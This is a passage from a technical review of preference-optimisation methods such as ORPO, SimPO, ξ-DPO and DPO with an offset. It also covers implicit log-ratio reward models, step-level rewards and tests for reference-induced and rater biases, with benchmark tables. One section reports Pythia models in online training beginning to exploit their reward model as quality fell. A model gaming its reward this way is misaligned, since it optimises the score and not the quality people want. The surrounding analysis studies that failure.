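The added term, $-\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$, keeps the policy close to the source of the preferred responses instead of the SFT model. Its average over preferred responses equals $\mathrm{KL}(p_w \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$ plus a constant, where $p_w$ is the distribution of those responses. The objective does not correct for length, however, and Meng and colleagues found that its outputs were on average 50% longer than SimPO's.

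Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) combines fine-tuning and preference training in a single stage. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, started from the observation that fine-tuning a small model on preferred responses alone also made the rejected ones more probable. Their loss adds a penalty for this:

$$-\log p(y_w) - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{p(y_w)}{1-p(y_w)} - \log \frac{p(y_l)}{1-p(y_l)}\right)$$

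Here $p(y)$ is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities, so ORPO normalises for length. *RainbowPO* (2024), which compares preference losses, describes this normalisation and the use of odds as ORPO's main differences from Contrastive Preference Optimization.

The likelihood term makes up most of the loss. If $p(y_w)$ is 0.5 and $p(y_l)$ is 0.4, the odds are 1 and 0.67, and the preference loss is 0.51. With λ = 0.1, the value Hong and colleagues used for Mistral, the preference loss contributes 0.05 to the total, while the likelihood term contributes 0.69. Using odds also multiplies each response's gradient by $1/(1-p(y))$. This factor grows with the probability, from 2 at 0.5 to 10 at 0.9, although Hong and colleagues describe it as amplifying the gradient when the probability is low.

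### Choosing the threshold

In DPO, the reference margin is the threshold that the policy margin must pass before the loss on a pair drops below 0.69. This threshold is zero when the objective uses plain probability, while SimPO uses one threshold for the whole dataset, measured per token.

Çağatan and Akgün argue that replacing the reference margin with a fixed value may lose little. The reference margins they plotted during a DPO run on Pythia 1B stayed in a fairly narrow range, but these were batch averages, which hide most of the variation between pairs. If individual margins had the standard deviation of 46.7 that Yang and colleagues measured on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, averages over 64 pairs would have a standard deviation of only about 6.

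A developer who knows how much better one response is can use that information to set the threshold. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, keep the reference and subtract an offset from the implicit reward gap:

$$-\log \sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l - \Delta), \qquad \Delta = \alpha\, f\big(\text{score}(y_w) - \text{score}(y_l)\big)$$

The function $f$ is increasing, and α = 0 gives ordinary DPO. If $f$ leaves the difference unchanged and α = 0.5, a pair scored 5 and 1 gets an offset of 2, and a pair scored 4 and 3 gets 0.5. Their starting weights are 0.88 and 0.62 instead of 0.5 for both. Training therefore pushes harder against a toxic response than against a slightly clumsy one. The reference margin can't ensure this because it reflects only how probable the two responses were under the reference model.

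Amini and colleagues tested the offset by steering GPT-2 Large towards positive film reviews. They looked for runs that no other run beat on both reward and KL divergence. Across three dataset sizes, 66% to 100% of these runs used the offset. In a similar experiment on avoiding toxic text, the share was 57% to 100%.

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ξ-DPO*, drop the reference and replace SimPO's margin with a ratio. With $a_w$ and $a_l$ again standing for the averages per token, the loss is

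$$\text{LeakyReLU}\left(\xi - \frac{a_w - a_l}{|a_w + a_l|}\right)^2$$

LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones, so the loss pushes a pair's ratio up to the threshold ξ but only weakly pulls it back down once it is above ξ. The ratio lies between −1 and 1, and β cancels out of it. Average log-probabilities of −0.8 and −1.0 give a ratio of 0.11, and so do −0.08 and −0.10, although the difference SimPO uses is ten times smaller in the second case.

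Fan and colleagues set ξ to a percentile of the ratios that the policy produces before training. They recommend the 90th to 95th percentile for datasets with small reward gaps and the 97th to 99.9th for datasets with large gaps. Training usually starts from the SFT model, so that model still influences the objective through ξ, which is one value for the whole dataset instead of one per pair.

Fan and colleagues argue that the effect of SimPO's margin, γ, varies too much with the data. On pairs with small gaps, raising γ from 1 to 6 cut the win rate from 49.5% to 3.2%, while on pairs with large gaps it barely changed. However, they used β = 2 for the small gaps and β = 10 for the large ones. A γ of 6 requires the preferred response's tokens to be, on average, 20 times as probable as the rejected one's at β = 2, but only 1.8 times at β = 10, so β alone could explain the difference. They report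 that their own method beats existing ones on several benchmarks and is robust to ξ within a reasonable range.

### Does removing the reference help?

Meng and colleagues argue that training should optimise the quantity that guides generation, which does not involve a reference model. After DPO, almost half of the training pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly had the opposite order by average log-probability. SimPO removes this discrepancy by using average log-probability as the reward.

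The match with generation is only approximate. Some search methods compare the average log-probabilities of complete responses, but ordinary sampling doesn't. Using log-probability alone was another case in which ranking accuracy improved but the answers didn't.

Liu and colleagues also object that some reported wins over DPO depended on a poor choice of β for DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, ORPO scored 14.7% and Zephyr, a model trained with DPO, scored 13.42%. But Zephyr used β = 0.1, and DPO reached 16.25% in a comparable setting with β = 0.01. Hong and colleagues' original comparison was also close. Two ORPO models had raw win rates of 11.33% and 12.20%, and Zephyr had 10.99%, each with a standard error of about one point.

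SimPO's lead doesn't seem to come from better tuning. In 2026, Yuan and colleagues retrained the main methods in the same setup and tried both β = 0.01 and β = 0.1 for DPO. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Method | Mistral-7B Base | Mistral-7B Instruct | Llama-3-8B Base | Llama-3-8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 22.6% | 35.1% | 24.3% | 40.9% |
| Contrastive Preference Optimization | 13.1% | 34.9% | 22.3% | 38.1% |
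| SimPO | 27.3% | 38.4% | 30.7% | 46.0% |
| Trust-Region DPO | 24.9% | 36.5% | 31.8% | 46.7% |
| RainbowPO | 28.4% | 35.7% | 30.3% | 46.7% |
| Full HyPO recipe | 32.8% | 38.9% | 34.7% | 49.5% |

On the same four starting models, DPO scored 5.6 points higher on average than in Meng and colleagues' experiments, but SimPO still led it by about 5 points on average. SimPO's lead is less reliable in other experiments. On a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, SimPO was 1.7 points ahead of DPO on the length-controlled win rate but 2.8 points behind on the raw win rate and 1.6 behind on Arena-Hard. Pan and colleagues (2025), using β values as low as 0.005, found that SimPO led DPO on both base models but trailed it on both instruction-tuned ones.

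Methods that keep a reference have largely caught up with SimPO. Trust-Region DPO, which updates the reference during training, beat SimPO on both Llama models and lost on both Mistral models. RainbowPO combines length normalisation with a mixture of the usual reference and a constant margin, and averages 35.3%, against 35.6% for SimPO. This near tie suggests that length normalisation and a suitable margin matter more than whether a reference is present. HyPO came first in all four settings, but its reference was a SimPO-trained model, so its success isn't evidence for or against keeping a reference.

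### When the policy writes its own training text

All these comparisons use fixed datasets. Çağatan and Akgün tested the entropy bonus in online reinforcement learning, where the policy generates new responses throughout training and a reward model scores them. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts and normalised the bonus by length.

At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, all three models soon began to exploit the reward model and their quality fell, whatever the size of the bonus. A KL penalty kept the two larger models stable at the same learning rate. At 10⁻⁷, the 1B model improved, but it did equally well without the bonus. The 2.8B model did not beat its SFT version even at 5 × 10⁻⁸.

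When the policy drifts towards text to which the reference model gives a low probability, the KL penalty grows and pulls it back. The entropy bonus instead rewards any response to which the policy itself gives a low probability, so it doesn't pull the policy back towards any particular model. To check whether the bonus was harmful, Çağatan and Akgün reversed its sign. This prevented the collapse of the 1B model at the higher learning rate, but no setting they tried produced stable improvement in the 2.8B model.

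A fixed dataset limits this kind of drift because training never rewards the policy for new text it discovers. The online results therefore don't contradict SimPO's offline success, but they are a reason to be cautious about dropping the reference model in online training. Çağatan and Akgün ran each configuration only once, on a single task, so the 2.8B model's unusually poor results may be partly due to chance.

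## The log-ratio as a scorer after training

A model trained with DPO can be used to score responses it didn't generate. Developers run the policy and its reference on the prompt and each candidate response, compute each candidate's log-ratio, and choose the candidate with the highest. β multiplies every score equally, so it doesn't change the ranking.

Scoring responses with the log-ratio after training requires the same reference model that was used in training, because a different one can reverse the ranking. The prompt also needs the same format as in training, including the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, because training changed the policy's probabilities for text in that format. Scores are comparable only between responses to the same prompt, because each prompt has its own zero point.

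### Scoring without the reference

DPO models were clearly less accurate without their reference model on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models that Lambert and colleagues released in 2024. The Mistral model that Liu and colleagues trained at β = 0.1 also ranked pairs far better with its reference than without it. However, the original reference is sometimes unavailable, and running it doubles the compute needed for scoring.

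The pair formula explains the drop. A DPO policy's margin is the reference model's margin plus what training added, and only the added part reflects the preference labels. Scoring without the reference can therefore rank the rejected response higher, even on a pair where training moved the policy in the right direction.

Reward Auditor, a later audit of reward models, sets the reference probability to 1 when the reference model is missing. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so the score becomes the policy's plain log-probability, which is biased towards short responses. A DPO model that does badly under this convention may still have learned the preferences well. The convention suits models trained on plain log-probability much better, because their training used the same score.

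### Comparison with explicit reward models

Even with the right reference, the log-ratio often scores responses less accurately than an ordinary reward model. Lin and colleagues reported in 2024 that it generalises less well to new kinds of data. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, looked for the cause by training both from the same language models, with the same preference pairs and Bradley–Terry loss.

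Explicit and implicit reward models differ only in how they compute the reward. An explicit reward model multiplies the network's final internal representation of the prompt and response by a learned vector to get a single score. The implicit reward model uses β times the log-ratio.

The team trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs, with three random seeds each. They tested the models on unseen UltraFeedback pairs, reworded and translated versions of those pairs, and mathematics and code. The table gives the average share of pairs ranked correctly.

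| Test pairs | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| RewardBench, mathematics | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| RewardBench, code | 75.4% | 83.0% |

The explicit models did better on all four versions of UltraFeedback, and the implicit models did better on two of the three sets from other domains. Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit rewards depend more on the particular words in a response, which makes them less robust when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't.

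The table supports the first half of this more clearly than the second. With rewording and translation, the explicit models lost 8.7 points on average and the implicit models lost 4.4, but both lost roughly a third of their lead over chance. The gap between the two types already existed on the ordinary test set. Razin and colleagues argue that this set is itself a change of wording, since its responses resemble the training responses in structure but use different words. Each test set has only 200 pairs, so a single model's accuracy has a standard error of about 3 points, and the difference in French may be noise.

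The two kinds of model differed much more on data from another source when they were trained on mathematics. After training on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, both ranked about 97% of unseen RewardMATH pairs correctly. On RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the explicit models reached 98.8% and the implicit ones 51.5%. Implicit models trained on general chat had scored 73.7% on those pairs, better than the ones trained on mathematics. The implicit models trained on RewardMATH had probably learned something specific to the form of its solutions.

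### How a reward comes to depend on particular words

A small example shows why the implicit reward behaves this way. Suppose a question has four possible answers, "yes", "no", "certainly" and "nope", with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. Raters prefer "yes" to "no". A training step raises the model's internal score for "yes" by 0.1 and lowers the one for "no" by 0.1, and the model then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. The log-probability of "yes" rises by 0.067 and that of "no" falls by 0.133. The log-probabilities of "certainly" and "nope" both fall by 0.033, even though "certainly" means the same as "yes".

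The implicit reward therefore gives "certainly" and "nope" the same score. Razin and colleagues prove this for one-token responses when training changes only the network's output layer, which holds a separate set of weights for each token. Tokens that never occur as training responses keep their original weights, so subtracting the reference leaves every pair of them exactly tied, and accuracy on these pairs stays at 50% however long training lasts. An explicit reward model can still rank them if the network's internal representation of "certainly" resembles that of "yes".

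Real training changes the whole network, so the researchers also ran a test without this restriction. They took prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, wrote a few preferred answers that agree and a few rejected ones that disagree, and trained four models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Both kinds of reward ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit reward was still right every time, but the implicit reward was right about 2% of the time.

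An accuracy of 2% is far below chance, so the implicit reward was ranking the paraphrases backwards rather than ignoring them. The wording probably explains this. Half of the original rejected answers begin with "My judgement", and all the preferred paraphrases begin with "My response". Training made "My" an unlikely first word, which would count against every preferred paraphrase. This fits the claim that implicit rewards follow surface tokens, but the size of the failure depends on the paraphrases chosen. With other openings, the accuracy might have been closer to 50%.

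### How much of the failure comes from the reference?

During training, the reference changes only the weight on each pair, not the direction of that pair's gradient. After training, it affects the score only because its log-probability is subtracted from the policy's. Raising the probability of "yes" lowers that of "certainly" because the policy's probabilities must sum to one, not because of the reference.

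When training has taught the model nothing about a pair such as "certainly" and "nope", subtracting the reference makes the two words tie. Without the subtraction, the starting model's preference between them would decide, and that preference may be right or wrong.

Razin and colleagues tested whether the reference causes the gap between implicit and explicit rewards, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and an implicit reward based on the plain log-probability. Like the usual implicit reward, this variant did worse than the explicit reward on reworded text and similarly or better in new domains. They conclude that the reference isn't the cause of the gap. The evidence comes from one starting model, and the variant's formula also omits β, which was 0.01 in the usual version, so the two may differ in more than the reference. Still, the finding agrees with the gradient argument. RewardBench's result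 doesn't contradict the finding, because those models were trained with a reference that was removed only for scoring.

In one variant of the explicit model, the language model is given a response and asked whether it is correct, and the probability of the word "Yes" is the reward. After training on UltraFeedback, this variant ranked 71.4% of unseen pairs correctly and 66.6% of reworded or translated ones, close to the explicit models' results. A token probability can therefore be a robust reward when the token is a verdict on the response, but robustness seems to suffer when the reward is the probability of the response itself.

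Another proposed explanation is that an implicit reward model has to learn to write good responses, which is harder than recognising them. The reference makes this unnecessary, because a response's score depends on its probability relative to the reference. Suppose the reference gives the correct answers to a problem a total probability of 10⁻¹² and the policy raises this to 10⁻⁸. The correct answers have gained about 9.2 in log-ratio, so the policy can pick them out even though it will almost never write one.

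Razin and colleagues prove a general version and demonstrate it on a puzzle. The task is to find a route through a network of ten points that visits each point once and returns to the start. A trained Pythia 1B model told valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the explicit reward model (98.0%), but it produced no valid routes.

### Longer responses and cumulative scores

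Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LaSeR*, found a different problem with long solutions. They sampled 32 attempts at one question from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, using Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, and tracked the cumulative log-ratio of this model to Qwen2.5-7B-Base, from which it had been trained with reinforcement learning. The log-ratio rose with the number of tokens in every attempt, and longer attempts tended to finish with higher scores. Wrong solutions are usually longer than correct ones, so the log-ratio would tend to favour them.

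A sum of token log-ratios can grow with length on the policy's own text because the average log-ratio at each token is a KL divergence, which is never negative. If the average is 0.02 per token, a 1,000-token response scores about 20 and a 4,000-token response about 80, even if both are equally good. In responses written by the reference model, the log-ratios are negative on average, so longer responses tend to score lower.

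The log-ratio doesn't have to rise with length. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the ideal policy's log-ratio is the reward divided by β, minus $\log Z(x)$. All correct attempts at a problem then have the same log-ratio, and all wrong attempts share a lower one, whether they take 500 tokens or 5,000. A steady rise with length suggests that the trained model differs from its reference in many small details of phrasing that have little to do with correctness. The plot illustrates this effect for only one problem, so it doesn't show how common the effect is.

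Dividing the cumulative log-ratio by length removes its steady rise. Suppose a correct attempt of 2,000 tokens has a cumulative log-ratio of 50 and a wrong one of 5,000 tokens has 100. The wrong attempt has the higher total, but the correct one has the higher average, 0.025 compared with 0.020. However, averaging also makes a single fatal error count for less in a longer attempt. An error that lowers the total by 10 lowers the average by 0.005 in the short attempt but by only 0.002 in the long one. In addition, if the model was trained on totals, the difference between two averages no longer estimates the log-odds that raters prefer one response to the other.

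Yang, Liu and colleagues avoid the sum altogether. They choose a special token that the model never uses and look at the probability that the policy would write it immediately after the finished solution. The score is

$$\beta_v\big[\log \pi_\theta(z \mid x, y) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid x, y)\big]$$

where $z$ is the special token and $\beta_v$ is 0.1. An extra loss during reinforcement learning trains this score towards 1 for correct solutions and 0 for wrong ones.

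For Qwen2.5-7B-Base, the reference's log-probability of the special token was about −23 and hardly varied across 300 problems and solutions. The researchers therefore replaced it with that constant. A solution scores 1 if the policy's log-probability of the token is −13, and 0 if it is −23. In a comparison on Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, the average F1 score for recognising correct and incorrect solutions was 79.4% with the constant and 79.3% with the actual reference. (F1 here combines the accuracy on correct solutions with the accuracy on incorrect ones, and is low if either is low.)

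Treating the reference as a constant is harmless here because the token is always the same. Over whole responses, the reference's log-probability can vary by hundreds, so Reward Auditor's convention discards much more. The single-token method is also less reliable outside mathematics. Its F1 on general reasoning questions was only 65% to 70% during training, which the researchers attribute partly to the model's weaker reasoning there and partly to an unreliable checker supplying the labels.

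### Rewards for individual steps

The log-ratio is a sum of token terms, so it can also grade a solution step by step. Process reward models do this for mathematical reasoning, but training them usually requires people or a lot of computation to label each step. Implicit PRM, a method from 2025, needs only a label for the final answer. Let $S_t$ be β times the cumulative log-ratio after $t$ tokens, and $T$ the length of the solution. The loss is $-\log \sigma(S_T)$ for a correct solution and $-\log \sigma(-S_T)$ for a wrong one. After training, $S_t$ estimates how well an unfinished solution is going. PRIME uses such rewards in reinforcement learning and keeps retraining the reward model on the policy's latest attempts.

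Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, object that training fits the score of the whole solution, while users rely on the scores of its parts. Suppose a correct solution has three steps and a total score of 3. The steps could score 1, 1 and 1, or 4, −3 and 2. The loss is 0.049 either way, but the second split gives a negative score to a step that may be sound.

A real dataset contains a handful of attempts per problem, and many ways of splitting each total score among the tokens fit those attempts equally well. The earlier result that an ideal policy's token scores are advantages would determine the split, but it assumes the policy has the right total for every possible solution, including every continuation of each unfinished text.

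Labelling single solutions creates a second difficulty, because the constant $\log Z(x)$, which cancels in a preference pair, remains. If the reference solves a problem 90% of the time, even a policy that always solves it can have an average log-ratio of at most log(1/0.9), or 0.11, on the reference's correct solutions. At β = 0.05, the value Gao and colleagues used for Implicit PRM, $S_T$ is then at most about 0.005 on average, which corresponds to a predicted chance of being correct of about 50%. A network can memorise higher scores for its training solutions, but it can't give such high scores to the reference's correct solutions in general.

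For reward models that keep training during reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues add the log-odds of the policy's success rate on the problem, so that a score of zero predicts that rate. They also give more weight to the rarer outcome. In a test on Llama 3.2 1B, the reward model's accuracy collapsed towards chance with neither correction, and either one alone prevented the collapse.

Their main proposal, the Implicit Prefix-Value Reward Model (IPVRM), addresses the unfinished solutions by keeping the log-ratio but applying the final label at every token. It divides $S_t$ by $t$ and pushes this average above 5 throughout a correct solution and below −5 throughout a wrong one. An early mistake that is later fixed therefore gets a positive label. They accept this because they want the score to reflect the chance of eventual success rather than the correctness of each step.

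The table compares three implicit reward models. The first three result columns give F1 on ProcessBench, a test of locating the wrong step in a solution. The last three give the percentage of problems solved when the reward model picks the best of 4, 16 or 64 attempts, averaged over the three attempt counts and two mathematics benchmarks.

| Starting model | Error location, DPO | Error location, Implicit PRM | Error location, IPVRM | Best attempt, DPO | Best attempt, Implicit PRM | Best attempt, IPVRM |
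|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 27.8 | 25.4 | 39.1 | 26.3 | 25.1 | 28.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.4 | 42.2 | 45.6 | 46.7 | 46.7 | 46.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 27.5 | 27.9 | 34.0 | 7.7 | 8.4 | 8.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31.9 | 30.0 | 38.3 | 19.9 | 20.3 | 20.7 |

IPVRM located errors better with all four models but was only slightly better at picking complete solutions. We would expect this if training on whole solutions determines a solution's total score but leaves uncertain how that score is divided within the solution. Part of the weakness may also come from the dependence on surface tokens that Razin and colleagues describe, because all three reward models trained on solutions with explicit labels for each kind of step, and ProcessBench uses a different layout.

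IPVRM also differs from Implicit PRM in its margin, its length normalisation and a β of 10, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of training on unfinished solutions. Without the margin, the Qwen3 0.6B version still scored 37.0 on locating errors, but its score for picking solutions fell to 26.1, about the same as DPO's. The margin therefore explains little of the gain in locating errors, but perhaps all of the gain over DPO in picking solutions on that model.

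A further complication for the argument that training should match use is that the scoring closest to IPVRM's training didn't give the best results at locating errors. IPVRM was trained on unfinished solutions, but for the error-location scores in the table, Gao and colleagues added up the log-ratios within the current step only. This gave better results than the cumulative score for all three methods. On Qwen3 0.6B, it raised IPVRM from 32.1 to 39.1 and Implicit PRM from 23.8 to 25.4. IPVRM leads under either way of scoring, so its training does seem to help.

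Scores for individual tokens remain weak evidence even with this method. The researchers cut solutions off at random points, tried the five most likely next tokens at each point, and had the model complete the solution once from each token. Across 2,500 such branches, the added token's score had a correlation of only 0.02 with whether the final answer was correct. A low correlation is expected because one token rarely decides a long solution, but it is still a good reason not to treat a token's log-ratio as a measure of whether that token was a good choice.

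### Choosing a reference for token rewards

When a reward model's log-ratio guides reinforcement learning, developers can again choose the reference model. Ordinary reinforcement learning updates only the tokens the policy wrote. Gao and colleagues also update other likely tokens at each position, and reward each one by the log-ratio of the reward model's probability to the reference model's. They tried two reference models: the original SFT model and the policy that had just generated the current batch of solutions.

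Suppose the SFT model gives a token a probability of 0.1, and the current policy and the reward model both give it 0.4. The token's log-ratio against the SFT model is 1.39, so training keeps raising its probability even though the policy already matches the reward model. If the current policy is the reference instead, the log-ratio is zero and training stops raising the probability. Gao and colleagues give another reason for preferring the current policy. With the SFT model as the reference, estimating values from the policy's own samples requires a correction factor for each token, and these factors vary more as the policy moves away from the SFT model.

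The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. The last column is for reinforcement learning with the same kind of reward model but without the updates to other likely tokens.

| Starting model | SFT model as reference | Current policy as reference | No updates to other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 15.2% | 16.7% | 16.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.8% | 4.8% | 4.7% |

The extra updates helped slightly when the reference was the current policy, but made the result worse when it was the SFT model. The differences are small and Gao and colleagues report no repeated runs, so the exact figures are uncertain. But on both models, changing the reference had a larger effect than adding the updates.

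## How to detect a bias that comes from the reference

A bias comes from the reference if one kind of response scores systematically higher than another of equal judged quality, and the size of the difference depends on the reference model or on the data behind it. To measure it, take a response $y$ with some attribute, such as an opening apology, and a version $\bar y$ without the attribute that raters consider just as good. The score gap between them is

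$$\text{tilt} = \beta\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(\bar y \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\bar y \mid x)}\right]$$

In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) call this the policy's tilt toward the attribute. Suppose the policy gives both versions the same probability and β = 1. The tilt is −1.39 if the reference's odds in favour of the apology are 4:1 and +1.39 if they are 1:4, although the policy and the answers are the same.

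A tilt can also have other causes. To tell them apart, developers can change one part of the process and keep the rest fixed.

| Possible source | Change | Keep fixed | If this is the source, the tilt will |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring reference | Reference model | Policy and responses | Change by a predictable amount |
| Labels | Raters | Responses and reference | Change after retraining |
| Policy training | Random seed or training length | Pairs and reference | Vary between runs |
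| Evaluation set | Comparison pairs | Policy and reference | Change without retraining |

DPO usually initializes the policy from the reference model, so swapping the reference before training can also change the starting policy. To isolate the reference's effect, developers should train with each reference from the same starting policy.

### A bias that all raters share

Preference labels can't separate a real difference in quality from a bias that every rater shares. Ferrara and colleagues prove this for their method, Bias-Adjusted DPO, which gives each annotator $k$ a number $\theta_k$ for how strongly that annotator favours a declared attribute. The loss on a pair is

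$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r_w - \hat r_l + \theta_k(\delta_w - \delta_l)\big)$$

where δ is 1 for a response with the attribute and 0 for a response without it. If two responses differ only in the attribute, the votes depend on the sum of the tilt and $\theta_k$.

Suppose 73% of votes favour answers signed "Emily" over identical answers signed "Greg", so the tilt and the annotators' bias sum to 1. A tilt of 1 with no annotator bias and a tilt of 0 with an annotator bias of 1 fit these votes equally well. But at β = 0.1, a tilt of 1 makes the policy's odds of "Emily" about 22,000 times the reference's, while a tilt of 0 leaves them unchanged.

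If annotators have judged enough pairs in common, their votes determine how their biases differ. The policy can't represent those differences, because the annotator's identity isn't one of its inputs. The bias they share depends only on the prompt and the response, so the implicit reward can include it.

This theorem is about what a policy can represent, not what training will do, but the team's experiments show that DPO does absorb shared bias. They added signatures to UltraFeedback responses and simulated 60 annotators who, on average, favoured woman-coded and black-coded names. For Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, DPO raised the probability of a woman-coded name from 50% in the reference model to 96%, and that of a black-coded name from 52% to 99%. With the bias adjustment, the final probabilities were about 55% and 60%.

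A score measured against this balanced reference would show that the policy favours the names, but not whether the names should be rewarded. To decide that, someone has to declare the attribute irrelevant or collect judgements from raters known to be unbiased. A tilt of zero means only that the policy has kept the reference's odds, so it doesn't prove that the policy is fair.

### Values inherited from the base model

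*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) traced differences between reward models back to the language models they started from. The researchers used ten leading models from the RewardBench leaderboard, four built on Gemma 2 and six on Llama 3, to score one-word answers to 54 prompts. Half the prompts asked for the best or greatest thing and half for the worst.

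The words came from dictionaries validated by psychologists, one of which covers agency (individual goals, such as success and ability) and communion (relationships, such as love and friendship). For the greatest thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed for the worst thing. On average, the ten top-scoring words for Gemma included five communion words and no agency words, while those for Llama included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. The contrast is relative, since communion words also outnumbered agency words at the top of Llama's lists.

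The same pattern appeared in the log-probabilities of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B before any reward training, in both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained versions. To rule out differences in preference data as the cause, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the two instruction-tuned models with identical data and settings. When they used 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed for about the first third of training and then persisted. With a second dataset, closing most of the gap took about 100,000 pairs. Even then, reward models built on Qwen2.5 3B still differed from both of the others.

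Other work suggests that the base model matters. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) found that reward models trained on the same small dataset performed very differently depending on their base model. According to *RewardBench 2* (2025), reward models rank text from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models do, and differences in preference data don't fully explain this.

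All of these are explicit reward models, whose scores contain no reference probability. The base model affects them through their initial weights. In a log-ratio, inherited values that training did not change cancel out if the policy and the reference share a base model, but remain in the score if they come from different families.

Christian and colleagues measured this second case by treating the log-ratio of Llama to Gemma as a reward, weighted by probability for reasons explained below. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 combinations of model sizes they compared. A developer who scored a Llama policy against a Gemma reference would therefore start out rewarding "Freedom" over "Love", even if the policy had no preference training.

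### Scoring the same responses against several references

The easiest test is to keep the policy and the responses fixed, swap the reference, and count the pairs in which a different response now scores higher. By the reference-swap formula, the higher-scoring response changes exactly when the policy margin lies between the two reference margins. For example, if the policy margin is −4 and the reference margins are −10 and −1, the relative margins are +6 and −3, so the swap changes which response scores higher.

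Useful references include the one used in training, its base model, and a model fine-tuned on different examples. Developers can also include the constant that *Reward Auditor* (2025) uses when the real reference is missing. They can add two copies of the training reference that differ only in random seed to estimate how many reversals to expect by chance.

If we swap the reference and count how many pairs of responses reverse order, the count shows how much the rankings depend on the reference, but not which ranking is right. In the ideal case, only the reference used in training recovers the raters' preferences, so reversals under an unrelated model don't show that training went wrong. A bias that all the tested references share won't cause reversals. The result is easier to interpret on matched responses that differ in one attribute than on ordinary pairs, where length, topic and style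 all vary.

This test follows from the formulas. The closest published measurement is Yuan and colleagues' count of negative reference margins, which doesn't measure how many verdicts would reverse if the reference changed.

### Splitting the pairs

Overall reward accuracy can hide a dependence on the reference. Suppose DPO training taught a policy nothing about quality and just shrank every margin to 90% of the reference's. On pessimistic pairs, where the reference margin is negative, the policy margin is now higher than the reference margin, so the implicit reward ranks every pair correctly. It ranks all the other pairs wrongly. If 55% of pairs are pessimistic, reward accuracy is 55%, which looks like weak learning. Measuring accuracy separately on the pessimistic pairs and the rest gives 100% and 0%, which reveals the dependence on the reference.

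Real differences will be smaller and harder to interpret. Pessimistic pairs may have longer preferred responses or more labelling mistakes, so developers should compare pairs of similar length and check a sample of the labels. This split also follows from the formulas.

Ferrara and colleagues published a related test, the held-out gap, which is the reward accuracy on pairs that differ in an attribute minus the accuracy on pairs that don't. They measured it on MultiPref, a dataset with votes from 227 real annotators who tended to favour longer and more heavily formatted answers.

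| Model and attribute | Gap after DPO | Gap after bias adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, length | 12.6 points | 0.1 to 1.9 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, length | 9.5 points | 3.4 to 4.6 points |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, formatting | 6.6 points | 0.0 to 0.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, formatting | 6.7 points | 3.3 points |

DPO barely changed how often the 8B model's answers contained Markdown (56.0% for the reference, 56.7% after DPO), but the implicit reward still had a gap of 6.7 points. Checking only the model's outputs would have missed this gap. Some of it may not be bias, because pairs that differ in length or formatting may also differ more in quality, which would make them easier to rank.

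The choice of comparison pairs can change the result even when the score and the model stay the same. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (Li, 2026) tested eight Qwen2.5 models on 5,120 RewardBench pairs. The score was the average log-probability per token, with no reference model ("reference" in the title means the source of the preference labels). The models gave the preferred response the higher score on 61% to 77% of pairs. Agreement with the labels was high on code and lower on adversarial questions, refusals and safety.

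Before blaming the reference for a change in accuracy, developers should check that the mix of test pairs and the prompt format are the same. A model that ranks 90% of code pairs and 50% of safety pairs correctly would score 82% on a test with four code pairs for every safety pair, but 58% if the proportions were reversed. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's agreement rose from 72% to 77% with a chat template instead of plain text.

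Li also calculates how many pairs such a test needs. At 95% confidence, 738 independent pairs are enough to keep the error below 5 percentage points, and 4,612 are enough to keep it below 2. In a split test, each group needs this many pairs.

### Regressing the score on probability and length

A regression uses the size of the reference margin, not only its sign, and can hold length and quality fixed. For pairs with the two responses in random order, one could fit

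$$\text{relative margin} = b \times \text{reference margin} + c \times \text{length difference} + d \times \text{quality difference} + \text{error}$$

The quality ratings should come from people or a judge model that had no part in the training. Comparing pairs of responses to the same prompt removes each prompt's separate zero point. A policy that only shrank every margin to 90% of the reference's would have b = −0.1. A positive b would mean training widened the reference's gaps. The coefficient c measures how much of the score comes from length, which matters because log-ratios on a policy's own text can grow with every token.

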